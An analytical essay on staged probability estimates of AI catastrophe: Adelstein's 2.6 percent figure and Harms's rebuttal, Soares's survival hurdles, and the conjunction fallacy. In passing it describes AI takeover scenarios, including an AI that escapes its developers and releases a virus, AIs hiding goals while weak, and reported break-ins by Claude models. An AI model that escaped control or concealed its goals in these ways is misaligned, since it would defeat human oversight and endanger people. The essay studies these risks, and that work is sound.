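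Kaufman could think of no other way to succeed that mattered. He put the chance of reviving the body itself below 0.1 percent because the chemicals that protect it from ice are so toxic. He accepted that his first version had too many middling numbers. It had so many categories labelled "other" that together they gave a 75 percent chance of failure, and he had since corrected this. Before starting, he had chosen a probability above which he would sign up to be frozen, and he had hoped to reach it, so he was not aiming for a low figure.

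Kaufman's replies on other routes and on his motives seem convincing. He was weakest on a point he partly conceded, that it is very hard to update enough on events one only imagines. A commenter on Yudkowsky's text took this further. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3 percent chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become popular and well funded. A popular industry would also attract research into revival, so most of the later obstacles would shrink together. Adjusting each of Kaufman's roughly 30 probabilities for explanations like this would have taken extraordinary care.

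Kaufman also defended staging in general. Businesses use it to predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy something, and he says it works much better than guessing the overall rate. Suppose 10,000 people visit a shop's website, 1,000 of them put something in their basket, and 300 of those pay. The shop can use these rates to predict what the next 10,000 visitors will do.

This shows that staging can work, but the shop had data that Silver and Kaufman lacked. It measured the 30 percent rate among people who had already filled a basket, so the figure is conditional on that step and nobody had to imagine it. Nobody can measure how often people stop a misaligned superintelligence after failing to align it.

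Critics of multiplying stages can make the same mistake by multiplying stages themselves. Someone might argue that a forecaster has a 90 percent chance of not setting the first figure too low, an 80 percent chance for the second, which is harder, and then 70, 60, 50 and 50 percent for the rest. Multiplying these gives only an 8 percent chance of avoiding an underestimate at all six stages, so the critic concludes that the final result is almost certainly too low. That doesn't follow, because a forecaster who handles the third stage well is more likely to handle the fourth well, and a figure that is too high can make up for one that is too low.

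Comparing a large set of staged forecasts with what later happened would settle the matter. Yudkowsky gave only two examples, and nobody will know for a long time whether Kaufman was right about cryonics.

### Which error does the most damage?

Updating too little as each stage happens may be a more serious problem in AI forecasts than ignoring other routes to catastrophe, which is the fault critics often raise. This is because the beliefs behind an AI forecast are so general. Someone who thinks that commercial pressure usually overpowers caution will expect companies to build dangerous systems, release them early and keep them running after an accident. Someone who thinks institutions usually cope will doubt all three. If the first two happened, the optimist ought to reconsider that general belief as well as the two predictions.

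Suppose a forecaster gives 80 percent weight to an optimistic theory of AI, on which each of five stages has a 30 percent chance, and 20 percent to a pessimistic theory, on which each has a 90 percent chance. Her initial overall chance for each stage is 42 percent, and multiplying the five chances together gives about 1.3 percent.

But each stage that happens is evidence for the pessimistic theory. Given that the earlier stages have happened, the probabilities should be:

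| Stage | Weight on the pessimistic theory beforehand | Chance that the stage happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 42% |
| 2 | 43% | 56% |
| 3 | 69% | 72% |
| 4 | 87% | 82% |
| 5 | 95% | 87% |

These multiply to 12 percent, about nine times the first answer. To get this answer, the forecaster has to assign 87 percent to a stage that looked like 42 percent on its own, even though she still thinks the optimistic theory is probably true.

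The reviewers of Carlsmith's report seem to have had general outlooks of this kind. Those who thought alignment would be hard also tended to think that a power-seeking AI would take over, although there were too few reviewers to be sure of the pattern.

Disagreement makes the problem worse. People usually estimate the risk from AI because someone else has given a figure they find too high or too low. If a friend bets against you on three football matches and wins all three, you have good reason to hesitate before the fourth, even if you can't see what was wrong with your reasoning. Similarly, if three stages went the way a pessimist predicted, you would have good reason to trust the pessimist more about the fourth. This is hard when you are only imagining the three successes, because you have to give weight to a way of thinking that you don't share and may not understand.

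How much the missing routes matter depends on what the forecast covers. Carlsmith estimates that the cases outside his conditions would at most double his figure, and updating too little can easily cause a larger error. Missing routes could be the bigger problem if someone uses a takeover estimate as an estimate of all catastrophes from AI.

### From five stages to 2.6 percent

The best recent argument about staging concerns a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The reviewer was Bentham's Bulldog, the pen name of the philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein. He listed five things that could prevent misaligned AI from killing or disempowering everyone, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed:

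| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails | Bad futures left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 900 |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% | 270 |
| Researchers find better methods in time | 70% | 30% | 81 |
| Near misses lead people to shut the AI down | 60% | 40% | 32 |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 26 |

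The result is 2.6 percent. Adelstein called a risk of that size insane and wanted the world to do much more about it, but 2.6 percent is far below the near-certainty in the book.

Adelstein denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy. He agreed that one can make almost anything look improbable with enough stages and enough false modesty, but pointed out that people also fail to multiply when they should. He had explicitly assumed that the earlier protections had failed. He also thought his stages were different from Silver's, because Trump would very likely get through the remaining stages if he got through three, whereas a misaligned AI that nobody had stopped might still be unable to kill everyone.

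Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that Adelstein had made all three of the errors Yudkowsky had described. Harms argued that people can say they are conditioning on the earlier stages without doing it well enough.

Harms particularly disliked Adelstein's suggestion of taking the "outside view" on each step, which roughly means judging it by how uncertain such questions usually are. He imagined a forecaster who asks whether humanity will survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027 if it survives 2026, and so on for a century. The forecaster knows nothing special about 2093, so a 99 percent chance of survival seems sensible for that year and every other. Multiplying these figures gives a 37 percent chance of surviving the century, so the forecaster predicts that catastrophe is likely. But people who had lived safely alongside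 superintelligence for 67 years should be much more than 99 percent sure of surviving the next one. Using a default number for every step can therefore exaggerate a risk as well as understate it.

Adelstein's answer is also close to 3.1 percent, which is what he would have got by giving every stage a 50 percent chance. His figures range from 30 to 90 percent and he argued for each of them, but the coincidence is still a reason to look closely at the individual stages.

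#### Will anyone build it?

Adelstein meant a 10 percent chance that nobody will build superintelligent agents even in the very distant future. Harms found that strange but didn't argue much with the number, because it included the possibility of a global ban. He objected that the book advocates such a ban. Its title is a claim about what happens *if* someone builds superintelligence, so the chance that nobody will is no evidence against it.

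Harms is right about this, but it makes little difference to the arithmetic. Adelstein's estimate of the risk rises from 2.6 percent to 2.9 percent if we assume that someone builds superintelligence. If we also leave out the chance that people shut the AI down after a near miss, it rises to 7.2 percent. That figure is a fairer measure of his disagreement with the book about what superintelligence would do if nobody stopped it.

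#### Is ordinary training enough?

Most of the disagreement is here. Adelstein thought that rewarding AI systems for good behaviour would probably produce good systems, as he believed it had so far. He was referring to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more common.

Harms objected that RLHF teaches models to tell people what they want to hear, and that companies increasingly rely on other methods. The commenter 1a3orn replied that Adelstein had been using "RLHF" as shorthand for today's alignment methods in general. Harms accepted that he should have considered this and added a note that much of his section might fail if 1a3orn was right. Another commenter thought that Adelstein hadn't used the term consistently and that Harms's reading had been reasonable.

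Adelstein also made a concession when Harms mentioned chatbots that had been hostile or had flattered their users. He said that existing models' niceness mattered less than the fact that "they weren't agentic". This weakens his argument, because he was predicting how systems that pursue goals by themselves would behave.

None of this has much to do with multiplication. If the 70 percent is wrong, that is because of how training works, and Adelstein would have to defend the same number in a one-stage argument.

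#### Can researchers find something better?

Harms's charge of double counting is strongest at this stage, which assumes that ordinary training has failed. Yet several of Adelstein's reasons for optimism rely on forms of ordinary training, such as shaping an AI's drives through reinforcement learning and having it practise in many different environments. He had already used them to support the previous 70 percent.

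Failure at the previous stage would also be evidence that alignment is hard. Most of the futures in which it is easy have already dropped out, so the 270 that remain are mainly ones in which it is hard. Any new method should therefore have a lower chance of working in them than it would have had at the start.

Some of Adelstein's reasons survive this objection. Researchers might learn to read an AI's thoughts or detect its lies, and earlier AI systems might help with the research. Harms doubts that anyone could trust the help of a system that isn't aligned, while Adelstein thinks people could check its work. If these reasons support a 40 percent chance of success instead of 70 percent, the total risk doubles to 5.2 percent.

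Harms would prefer to merge the two alignment stages. On Adelstein's figures, the chance that at least one works is 91 percent. Merging them doesn't change the product, but it makes the claim easier to judge, because a reader who accepted a 70 percent chance for each stage may hesitate to say that humanity has a 91 percent chance of aligning superintelligence.

#### Will a near miss save us?

Adelstein expected AI systems to do something alarming before they were able to take over, and thought people would probably respond by shutting them down. He told Harms that the first murder by an AI might be enough to prompt a shutdown.

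Harms answered that five things would have to go right: the AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, act together, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. Adelstein had written that five steps, each with an 80 percent chance, have only about a one in three chance of all happening. Harms quoted this back to him and called Adelstein's 60 percent estimate "insanely overconfident".

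Harms's reply is effective, but it is also a multiple-stage argument, and it should meet the standard he sets for Adelstein. The steps are closely linked, because a disaster big enough to unite governments would also be hard to miss and would make a lasting ban more popular. The ban also might not have to be permanent if it lasted until researchers solved alignment. The five steps need to average about 90 percent each to reach Adelstein's 60 percent, which isn't absurd if each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened.

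The historical evidence is mixed. Adelstein cited the reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl, but Harms pointed out that many countries kept their reactors and some are building more. Harms thinks governments would be more likely to close civilian AI projects and start racing with state-controlled ones. The incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems haven't led to a ban, but they were much smaller than the disaster Adelstein has in mind. Lowering Adelstein's figure from 60 percent to 33 percent would raise the original 2.6 percent to 4.3 percent.

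#### Could the AI win?

Adelstein suggested that an AI might need to run many experiments before it could kill everyone, and might not be able to hide them. He also suggested that there might be no cheap technology capable of killing everyone. Harms replied that by this point people have already failed to notice the danger or failed to act on it, so the AI may not need to hide. He is right that Adelstein's first reason depends on a protection that has already failed, but his reply doesn't affect the second. This stage has little effect on the total probability anyway, which would rise only from 2.6 to 3.2 percent even if the AI were certain to win.

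#### What the objections add up to

Harms also said that the list leaves out other routes, including misuse, gradual disempowerment, and a single rogue AI in a world of mostly aligned ones. He acknowledged that Adelstein had considered misuse separately and thought it more likely than a takeover by misaligned AI. The 2.6 percent estimate was not meant to cover misuse, so that objection is weak. The objection about a single rogue AI is stronger, because this is a form of misalignment and Adelstein seems to treat the problem in his list as solved once most systems are safe.

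If we accept both of the larger corrections, with a 40 percent chance for better methods and 33 percent for a shutdown, the risk rises from 2.6 to 8.7 percent. These replacement figures are only illustrations, but they suggest that flaws in the staging could have lowered Adelstein's estimate by a factor of about three. The corrected figure would be close to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of roughly 10 percent, and Harms wrote that Adelstein, by his own standards, should be closer to Ord than to the average thinker.

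Correcting the way Adelstein combined his stages would still leave his estimate of the risk far below Yudkowsky and Soares's. For the risk to exceed 90 percent once someone builds superintelligence, the other four protections would have to fail with an average probability of more than 97 percent each. Someone could believe that, but only because of their views on AI training and governments.

Adelstein defended his estimate again in February 2026 on the Doom Debates podcast episode *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%*. The host, Liron Shapira, who puts the risk at 50 percent, raised the multiple-stage objection early on. Shapira later commented under Harms's post that he had warned Adelstein about the fallacy but hadn't been able to pin down what was wrong with the stages, as Harms had by finding the double counting. This fits the complaint that Yudkowsky's critics made ten years earlier, since naming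 the fallacy wasn't enough to show what was wrong with the estimate.

Harms recommended replacing the five stages with two, whether anybody will build superintelligence and whether it will be fine if they do. This leaves less room for double counting and for middling probabilities. But "it will be fine" covers several different possibilities, and two people who both give it 50 percent might disagree about how likely each one is. With five stages, readers could see that most of the argument was about training.

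### A test for staged estimates

Four checks would have caught most of the mistakes in these examples.

1. Try to describe a future in which one of the stages fails and the event happens anyway. If this is easy, the stage isn't necessary, and the product is too low unless the estimate covers those futures separately.
2. Before giving a figure for a later stage, write down the most likely explanation for the earlier stages having happened. Then cross out any argument that this explanation has already defeated. Adelstein would have had to cross out reinforcement learning when he came to better methods.
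3. Merge neighbouring stages and estimate the merged stage without looking at the old figures. If the new answer is very different from the old product, at least one of the two needs to change.
4. Apply the same method to the other possible outcomes. The results should add up to about 100 percent, which Silver could have checked in August 2015 by making a list for each of Trump's rivals.

An estimate can pass all four and still be very low. A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* observed that you are still unlikely to both win the lottery and be struck by lightning.

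## Why think survival needs many things to go right?

A list of things that humanity has to get right can mislead in the same way as a list of stages. A long enough list can make survival look unlikely, just as Adelstein's five steps made catastrophe look unlikely.

Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2022), listed things that must go right for humanity to survive in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. People kept telling him that he seemed to be predicting a catastrophe that could happen only if events unfolded in a very specific way. He replied that he thinks this is true of survival instead.

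### Soares's hurdles

Some of the hurdles concern the state of the world. There has to be a way of using an early AGI to prevent the world's destruction, and a leading organisation has to know about and accept it. That organisation needs enough time to build the AGI, align it and use it. Soares thinks this very likely requires either that nobody else can build AGI for several years, or that everyone who can is very cautious and avoids pressuring the others. Governments also have to avoid mistakes that would stop the plan.

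Other hurdles are technical. The people working on alignment have to play a central part in building the AGI, see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and take a productive approach. Unless they have plenty of time, many people must also be able to work on the problems at once. And those working on alignment must do much of the work before there is an AGI to study, or the world has to hold off using a misaligned AGI until they finish.

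The other conditions apply inside the organisation. The team has to care about alignment in the right way. Soares thinks this rules out people who believe that raising an AGI with kindness is enough. Its managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under enormous pressure. Its staff have to notice warning signs and may need a lot of influence to get anyone to act on them. The team also mustn't split up, or leak its technology or insights, because that would help rivals catch up and leave less time for alignment.

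That makes about 15 hurdles. If they were independent and humanity had an 80 percent chance of clearing each one, its chance of clearing them all would be less than 4 percent. Even with a 95 percent chance at each hurdle, it would be 46 percent.

Soares calls the list a toy model. He puts the overall risk at more than 90 percent, without giving figures for the individual hurdles or multiplying them. He leaves out misuse because he thinks people who had cleared all these hurdles would probably handle it sensibly.

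He has not become more hopeful since. *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025) quotes him as saying the probability of extinction is "at least 95%" if current trends continue. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he thought it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. These figures measure different things, so they don't show how much his view has changed.

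### Which hurdles could humanity skip?

A hurdle, like a stage, isn't necessary if humanity could fail at it and still survive, and Soares concedes that clearing some of his hurdles can make up for failing at others. A good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team or poor coordination between countries. This can greatly raise the chance of survival. Suppose there are three independent hurdles, and humanity has an even chance of clearing each. Its chance of survival is 12.5 percent if it has to clear all three and 50 percent if any two are enough.

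Lintz developed this idea in *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* (2022) after a conversation with Soares. He reduced the hurdles to technical alignment, careful decisions about when to deploy an AGI, and coordination between those who could deploy one. In his model, humanity needs a total of 100 points across the three. It could score about 33 on each, or 90 on one and 5 on each of the others, but it generally needs some points on all three because even a perfect technical solution is useless if nobody adopts it.

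In one of Lintz's stories, researchers find a complete solution that is easy to apply and send it to every laboratory in the world. Despite intense competition, even poor leaders use it because they can see that it works. In another, hardly anyone works on the right technical problem, but the United States and China both understand the danger and refuse to deploy AGI for 50 years, until emulated human minds find a solution. Lintz considers such outstanding success at a single pillar unlikely, and thinks people should work on all three.

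Humanity might also survive without clearing these hurdles. Soares mentions that someone could develop fast emulations of human brains before AGI, and he accepts that the chance of survival is at least as high as the chance of avoiding the alignment problem in such a way. A ban on superintelligence could have the same effect. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement by Soares and others at MIRI, holds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. A successful ban would make most of the hurdles inside AI companies irrelevant, but achieving one has its own difficulties, as Harms's five steps showed.

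A commenter called titotal objected that Soares's model relies on an unstated premise, that an early rogue AI would certainly defeat humanity. Bensinger defended the premise, replying that he thinks human intelligence is a low bar. He pointed out that AlphaGo Zero surpassed 2,500 years of human thought about the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself, which he called a strong hint rather than a proof. Go is much simpler than a struggle for control of the world. If the hurdles alone gave humanity a 7 percent chance of survival, but a rogue AI that got past them had a 20 percent chance of losing, humanity would survive about 26 percent of the time.

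### One cause behind many hurdles

Soares raises another objection to his own argument, which is that it may commit, in reverse, the multiple-stage fallacy he had warned people about. Hurdles are linked, so a world that clears one is more likely to clear the next.

He agrees that they are linked, and that humanity's chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances. But he thinks the main link is humanity's general competence, which he rates very low. He writes that listing more problems can't lower his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about competence.

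Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the world is competent. If it is, it has a 90 percent chance of clearing each of three hurdles. Otherwise, it has a 30 percent chance of clearing each. The overall chance of clearing any one hurdle is 42 percent, and multiplying that figure across all three gives a 7 percent chance of survival.

The true figure is 17 percent. Once the world has cleared the first hurdle, the chance that it is competent rises from 20 to 43 percent, so its chance of clearing the second is 56 percent. After two successes, its chance of clearing the third is 72 percent. The arithmetic is the same as for the forecaster torn between an optimistic and a pessimistic theory of AI, except that here the mistake understates the chance of survival rather than the chance of catastrophe.

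The mistake grows with the number of hurdles. With ten hurdles, multiplying the 42 percent figures gives a survival chance of about 1 in 6,000, but the correct figure is 7 percent. Almost all of that 7 percent comes from the possibility that the world is competent, since an incompetent world has practically no chance of clearing all ten.

Soares's claim about a minimum holds only if a competent world would clear nearly every hurdle. In the example, the chance of competence is 20 percent, but the chance of survival is only 7 percent, because even a competent world fails at one hurdle in ten. If it cleared each hurdle 99 percent of the time, the overall chance of surviving all ten would be 18 percent.

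Soares's reply therefore answers the charge of bad arithmetic, but it makes the argument depend mostly on one judgment, the chance that the world is competent. With three hurdles, raising that chance from 20 to 50 percent raises survival from 17 to 38 percent. Getting survival below 10 percent, as Soares does, requires putting the chance of competence at about 10 percent or less.

### How competent does humanity have to be?

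Soares's main evidence is the response to Covid-19. By his account, the US federal government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and warned citizens not to use such equipment. Some people hope that a frightening but limited AI accident will make governments act. Soares thinks Covid-19 was a similar warning about pandemics, and that the response shows how little such warnings achieve.

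He also thinks other people are optimistic because technical researchers know that alignment research is going badly but imagine that policymakers have things under control, while policymakers imagine the same about the researchers. If he is right, people tend to be too hopeful about the hurdles they know least about, and asking an expert on each hurdle would give a gloomier picture than asking any one person about all of them.

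In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky (2023) argues that humanity might survive without much competence. Even assuming that the fields working on AI risk grow no larger and make no surprising discoveries, he gives humanity a more than 10 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover. He writes that most successful human projects look like "dumpster fires" from close up. His examples include the eradication of smallpox and the fact that no nuclear weapon has exploded since 1945 except in tests. Flawed protection can still work, as when a bed net with large holes keeps someone from catching malaria.

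In his story, aligning AI of roughly human ability is fairly easy. Companies do it partly to avoid lawsuits, using ordinary measures such as training some AI systems to look for faults in others. Aligned systems then greatly outnumber misaligned ones, and they help with research, computer security and the monitoring of dangerous projects. Any of several developments could then be enough to prevent catastrophe, such as a cheap alignment method that also works for stronger systems, or a demonstration of danger that persuades governments to act.

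Karnofsky considers three reasons why this story might be hopeless. AI could go from human level to far beyond it too quickly. It could be hard to reach even human level without giving the AI ambitious goals of its own. Or a few misaligned systems could cause a catastrophe even if aligned ones outnumber them. He finds each less than 50 percent likely, but any one of them might be enough to make the story fail. If each independently had a 40 percent chance of being true, there would be only a 22 percent chance that all three were false. That fits his claim of more than 10 percent, but it wouldn't support a much stronger one.

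Conditions have also become less favorable than he hoped. He was encouraged that the best models of the time had learned mostly by predicting human text, with only a little reinforcement learning, but he guessed that this would get worse. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning, which made the late version of o3 more sensitive to its grader.

The exchange between Soares and Karnofsky points to a second shared cause, the difficulty of alignment. Many of Soares's hurdles matter only if alignment is very hard. If ordinary training were enough, a careless team with hasty managers and a leaked design might still produce an AI that did no harm, and so might its rivals. Someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that alignment is that easy can't put the chance of avoiding a misalignment catastrophe much below 30 percent, however many hurdles are on the list. Soares can reach his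 estimate only if he is confident that alignment is very hard as well as that the world is incompetent.

### Twenty-four changes at once

An online dialogue between two invented characters, Doomimir and Simplicia, applies the same dispute to the technical part of the problem. Doomimir supposes that two dozen things change between the time when an AI is weak enough to correct and the time when a failure is fatal. Even if developers foresee three-quarters of the changes, he says, some of their solutions will fail on the first try that matters, and so will their responses to the changes they did not foresee.

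Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. If developers have a 95 percent chance of coping with each of 24 changes, independently, they have only a 29 percent chance of coping with them all. If the right answer is 90 percent, someone who treats the changes as independent would have to give each a 99.6 percent chance to reach it, and few people would dare to. She takes this as a sign that splitting the problem into 24 parts was a bad idea.

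Simplicia's example is AI that makes pictures. Before it existed, a sceptic could have said that such a program would have to learn what hands look like, what birds look like, which colours go well together and so on, and that nobody could solve all these problems at once. But the problems weren't independent, and a network that learned general patterns from many pictures solved many of them together. She hopes that good behaviour will carry over to new situations in a similar way.

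Doomimir calls this a stupid question and never answers it, but a reader of the dialogue replied that nobody got image generators right on the first attempt. The early programs produced very strange pictures, and developers could improve them step by step because a bad picture does no harm. The example therefore shows that many problems can have a shared solution, but not that people can find it without trial and error.

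*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* makes a similar point with a thought experiment in which someone builds the first steam-powered vehicle and any mistake is fatal. The builder can learn from earlier steam pumps but has never heard of brakes or steering. People did solve this engineering problem, but it could have killed them if they had been allowed only one attempt.

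Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, added that if a team notices and fixes three problems in a row, its record should make us less confident that it will prevent a fourth before it occurs. We would have more reason for hope if the team had prevented every minor problem in advance, or if its kind of AI didn't have minor problems.

Suppose half of all teams prevent 95 percent of problems in advance and the other half prevent only 50 percent. A team picked at random has about a 73 percent chance of preventing its next problem. If it prevented the last three, the chance rises to 89 percent. If it failed to prevent the last three but repaired them afterwards, the chance falls to 50 percent. Those repairs are evidence that the team can fix problems, but a problem that nobody can repair has to be prevented. A company that counts the repairs as successes could therefore overestimate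 its chance of avoiding such a problem.

Anthropic responded in this way when it searched its records after the break-ins by its Claude models. The search is reassuring about accidents that leave time for such a response, but less so about those Doomimir has in mind.

The importance of the first critical attempt is also debatable. According to a commenter on Lintz's post, Christiano thinks weaker AI systems could delay the point at which a failure becomes fatal, though not for ever, for example by strengthening defences. The number of attempts before that point would then depend partly on how people use the weaker systems. But more attempts help only with problems that show up before then, and an AI that hides its goals while it is weak would keep the most important problem hidden.

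### How much of what people value has to survive?

The technical hurdles are higher if an AI's goals have to match human values closely. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that they do. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but doesn't dislike boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and repeats it until the end of time. Another mind enjoys the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it really has. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so it can't enjoy them.

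In each case the AI has most human values, yet Yudkowsky thinks the resulting future is worth almost nothing. He says there is more than one value whose absence alone could ruin the future, though he doesn't say this of every value. A good future then needs many things to go right together. Grace explains that the standard case for AI risk uses this as one reason to expect that goals close to ours would still lead to disaster.

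Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, expects AI to be badly misaligned by default, but thinks the target for alignment is wider than Yudkowsky does. An AI doesn't need a complete list of human values unless it will decide the future itself. It could arrange for people to think for a long time about what they want and then accept their conclusions, or gain power and hand it over to some person or institution. Handing over power might lead to a permanent dictatorship, but perhaps not to extinction. Byrnes also doubts that any single scale can measure how good a future is.

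Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, make a related argument about futures in which humanity survives. They call a future "mostly-great" if it is at least half as valuable as the best one humanity could realistically achieve, with extinction counting as zero. A future falls short of this if a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction would be better than getting it for certain.

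They describe a world that many people would call a utopia. A hundred billion people are happy and free, there is no war, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. Even this world might lose most of its possible value through a mistake its inhabitants never notice. The inhabitants might treat conscious computer programs as property, misunderstand what makes a life go well, or stay on a few planets when they could have filled a galaxy with flourishing lives. People disagree about which of these are mistakes, so there may be no choice that every reasonable moral view would accept.

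Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as a product of several factors, each between 0 and 1, to show how one flaw can do so much damage. Factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected value of the future is about 0.03, and only about 1 future in 1,000 reaches 0.48.

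This model also assumes that the factors are independent, and a shared cause changes its results even more than it changed the results for the three hurdles. Wisdom and open-mindedness, for example, would probably help a society do well on most of the factors. If all five factors always had the same value, the expected value of the future would be 0.17, and 13 percent of futures would be mostly-great instead of fewer than 1 in 1,000. Moorhouse and MacAskill recognise that a society might deliberately aim for the best outcome, and they discuss that possibility separately.

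*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises the model for leaving out futures that are worse than nothing. A future full of suffering, for instance, would need a negative value, but a product of positive numbers is always positive.

A future can fall far short of the best one without being a catastrophe. Moorhouse and MacAskill separate the chance of surviving this century from the value of the future if humanity survives. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against thinking of a future as barren just because it has only a tiny fraction of the best possible value. Our own world, with all its harm and pain removed, might be such a future.

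The hurdles to a mostly-great future therefore don't belong on a list of hurdles to survival. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of a mostly-great future. The overall chance of a mostly-great future is then 8 percent, but the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, not 92. In the remaining 72 percent of cases, people survive and stay in charge of their future, and many of them may live very well.

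## Do arguments for doom commit the conjunction fallacy?

People who expect catastrophe often explain it with a story. For example, a company trains an AI with hidden goals, the AI copies itself to computers around the world, and it releases a virus once it has robots to replace human workers. Each detail makes the story easier to picture, which can make it feel more likely. But the story comes true only if every detail does, so adding a detail can't raise its probability. Critics say people believe in doom because they find such stories convincing and forget to multiply the probabilities of the steps.

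Kruel made this charge at length in his 2012 post *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*. He thought the case for donating to the Singularity Institute consisted mainly of "highly specific, conjunctive, non-evidence-backed speculations". An intelligence explosion, he argued, needs five premises to be true together:

1. Fast, dangerous self-improvement is logically possible.
2. It is physically possible.
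3. It is economically feasible.
4. It is the default outcome of creating AGI.
5. People will develop AGI quickly.

Four more conditions had to hold for the institute to deserve the money, including that it could work out how to make AI friendly and that its work wouldn't increase the danger. Kruel gave no probabilities but concluded that the case was "strongly conjunctive".

The first three of his five premises are together exactly as probable as the third alone, because anything economically feasible is also physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible. A reader who gave each of the five premises a 50 percent chance and multiplied would get about 3 percent. Counting the first three as one gives 12.5 percent, if the rest are independent.

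Kruel's reasons for doubting particular premises matter more than the number of premises. For example, he asked why developers couldn't detect an AI's plans if the AI understood itself well enough to predict its own improved versions. This objection was stronger when people expected to write an AI's algorithms by hand. Developers now train systems by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers, and they understand little about how the resulting systems work. But the strength of the objection doesn't depend on how many premises the argument has.

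### What critics mean by the charge

Strictly, the conjunction fallacy means judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts, as many people did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment about a woman called Linda. Someone would commit it by giving a 3 percent chance to human extinction through AI but a 5 percent chance to an AI escaping from a laboratory and killing everyone with a virus. The virus is one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction through AI overall. A person has to make both judgments to commit the fallacy, and published arguments for doom rarely contain both.

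More often, critics mean that someone has overestimated the probability of a long conjunction. A person who gives extinction a 5 percent chance and the virus story 4 percent correctly rates the story as less likely, but 4 percent may still be a hundred times too high. That would be a mistake about how likely the steps are, and critics can show it only by examining those steps.

Some people who argue for doom do multiply the probabilities of their premises. *The Basic Case For Doom* has four premises: people will build superintelligent AI, it will pursue long-term goals, people will fail to align it, and the unaligned AI will kill everyone or do something similarly bad. According to the post, a reader who gives each premise 50 percent ends up with 1 in 16, or about 6 percent, which is far from certain doom but still an alarming chance of extinction.

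A more damaging complaint is that all the stories assume alignment is hard. According to a Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the risk of extinction depends on three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. If alignment turns out to be easy, all the stories about misaligned AI fail together. Kruel raised this objection about shared assumptions in 2011, and it applies to dull stories as much as to vivid ones.

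### Does the story have to be true?

The second part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a story about an AI called Sable. It escapes from its developers and creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and access to physical resources. Eventually it makes the Earth uninhabitable for humans.

In *Resources for Part II*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that this story "isn't a prediction". They apply the conjunction rule to it themselves, noting that each of their choices may seem plausible but a few such choices together make the whole path very unlikely. They claim only that many paths lead to the same end.

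This is a fair reply if the details are replaceable. Suppose a fire officer warns a family with a story about a cigarette dropped on the sofa. If the family answers that nobody smokes, most of the danger remains, because a candle or a faulty plug could also start a fire. Answering that nothing in the house can burn would address all these stories.

In his *Book Review*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who agrees with the book's thesis if the word "probably" is added, identifies the steps in the Sable story that are hardest to accept: the copies of Sable work together, Sable gets well ahead of other AI systems, and people fail to organise a response. He doubts that changing these steps would save humanity. He thinks many people would suspect that something was going wrong but that this would make little difference, and he expects competition between several superintelligences to end badly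 too.

If he is right, the details don't matter much, but he needs a separate argument for each of these claims. Someone who thinks rival AI systems would expose Sable and help people stop it is disputing more than a detail.

In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk worries that readers who quibble with the Sable story may think they have refuted the whole book. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and accept the book's thesis because they found the story gripping.

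### The slogan test

In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), Yudkowsky suggested a way to check whether an argument depends on its details. The arguer first works it out in full, with consistent details, and then tries to compress it until it fits on a T-shirt. If the short version is still recognisable, even if it sounds naive, that helps to show that the argument doesn't need every detail to be true at once.

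Yudkowsky gave three slogans for the idea that AI could improve explosively. The first was a question about what will happen to the pace of progress in computing when computers do the research. The second was that human brains have much the same design as chimpanzee brains but are far more powerful, so a small improvement must bring a large gain. The third was that humans have only four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, while an AI might suddenly acquire a thousand times as much computing power. He thought an explosion could happen even if only one of these was true.

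He also quoted a passage by the psychologist Robyn Dawes that helps explain why people tell one story instead of several. Prosecutors don't tell a jury that the defendant killed either for money, out of jealousy or for revenge, because listing alternatives makes them sound unsure, even though that claim is more probable than any one motive. Someone writing about AI has the same reason to choose a single story.

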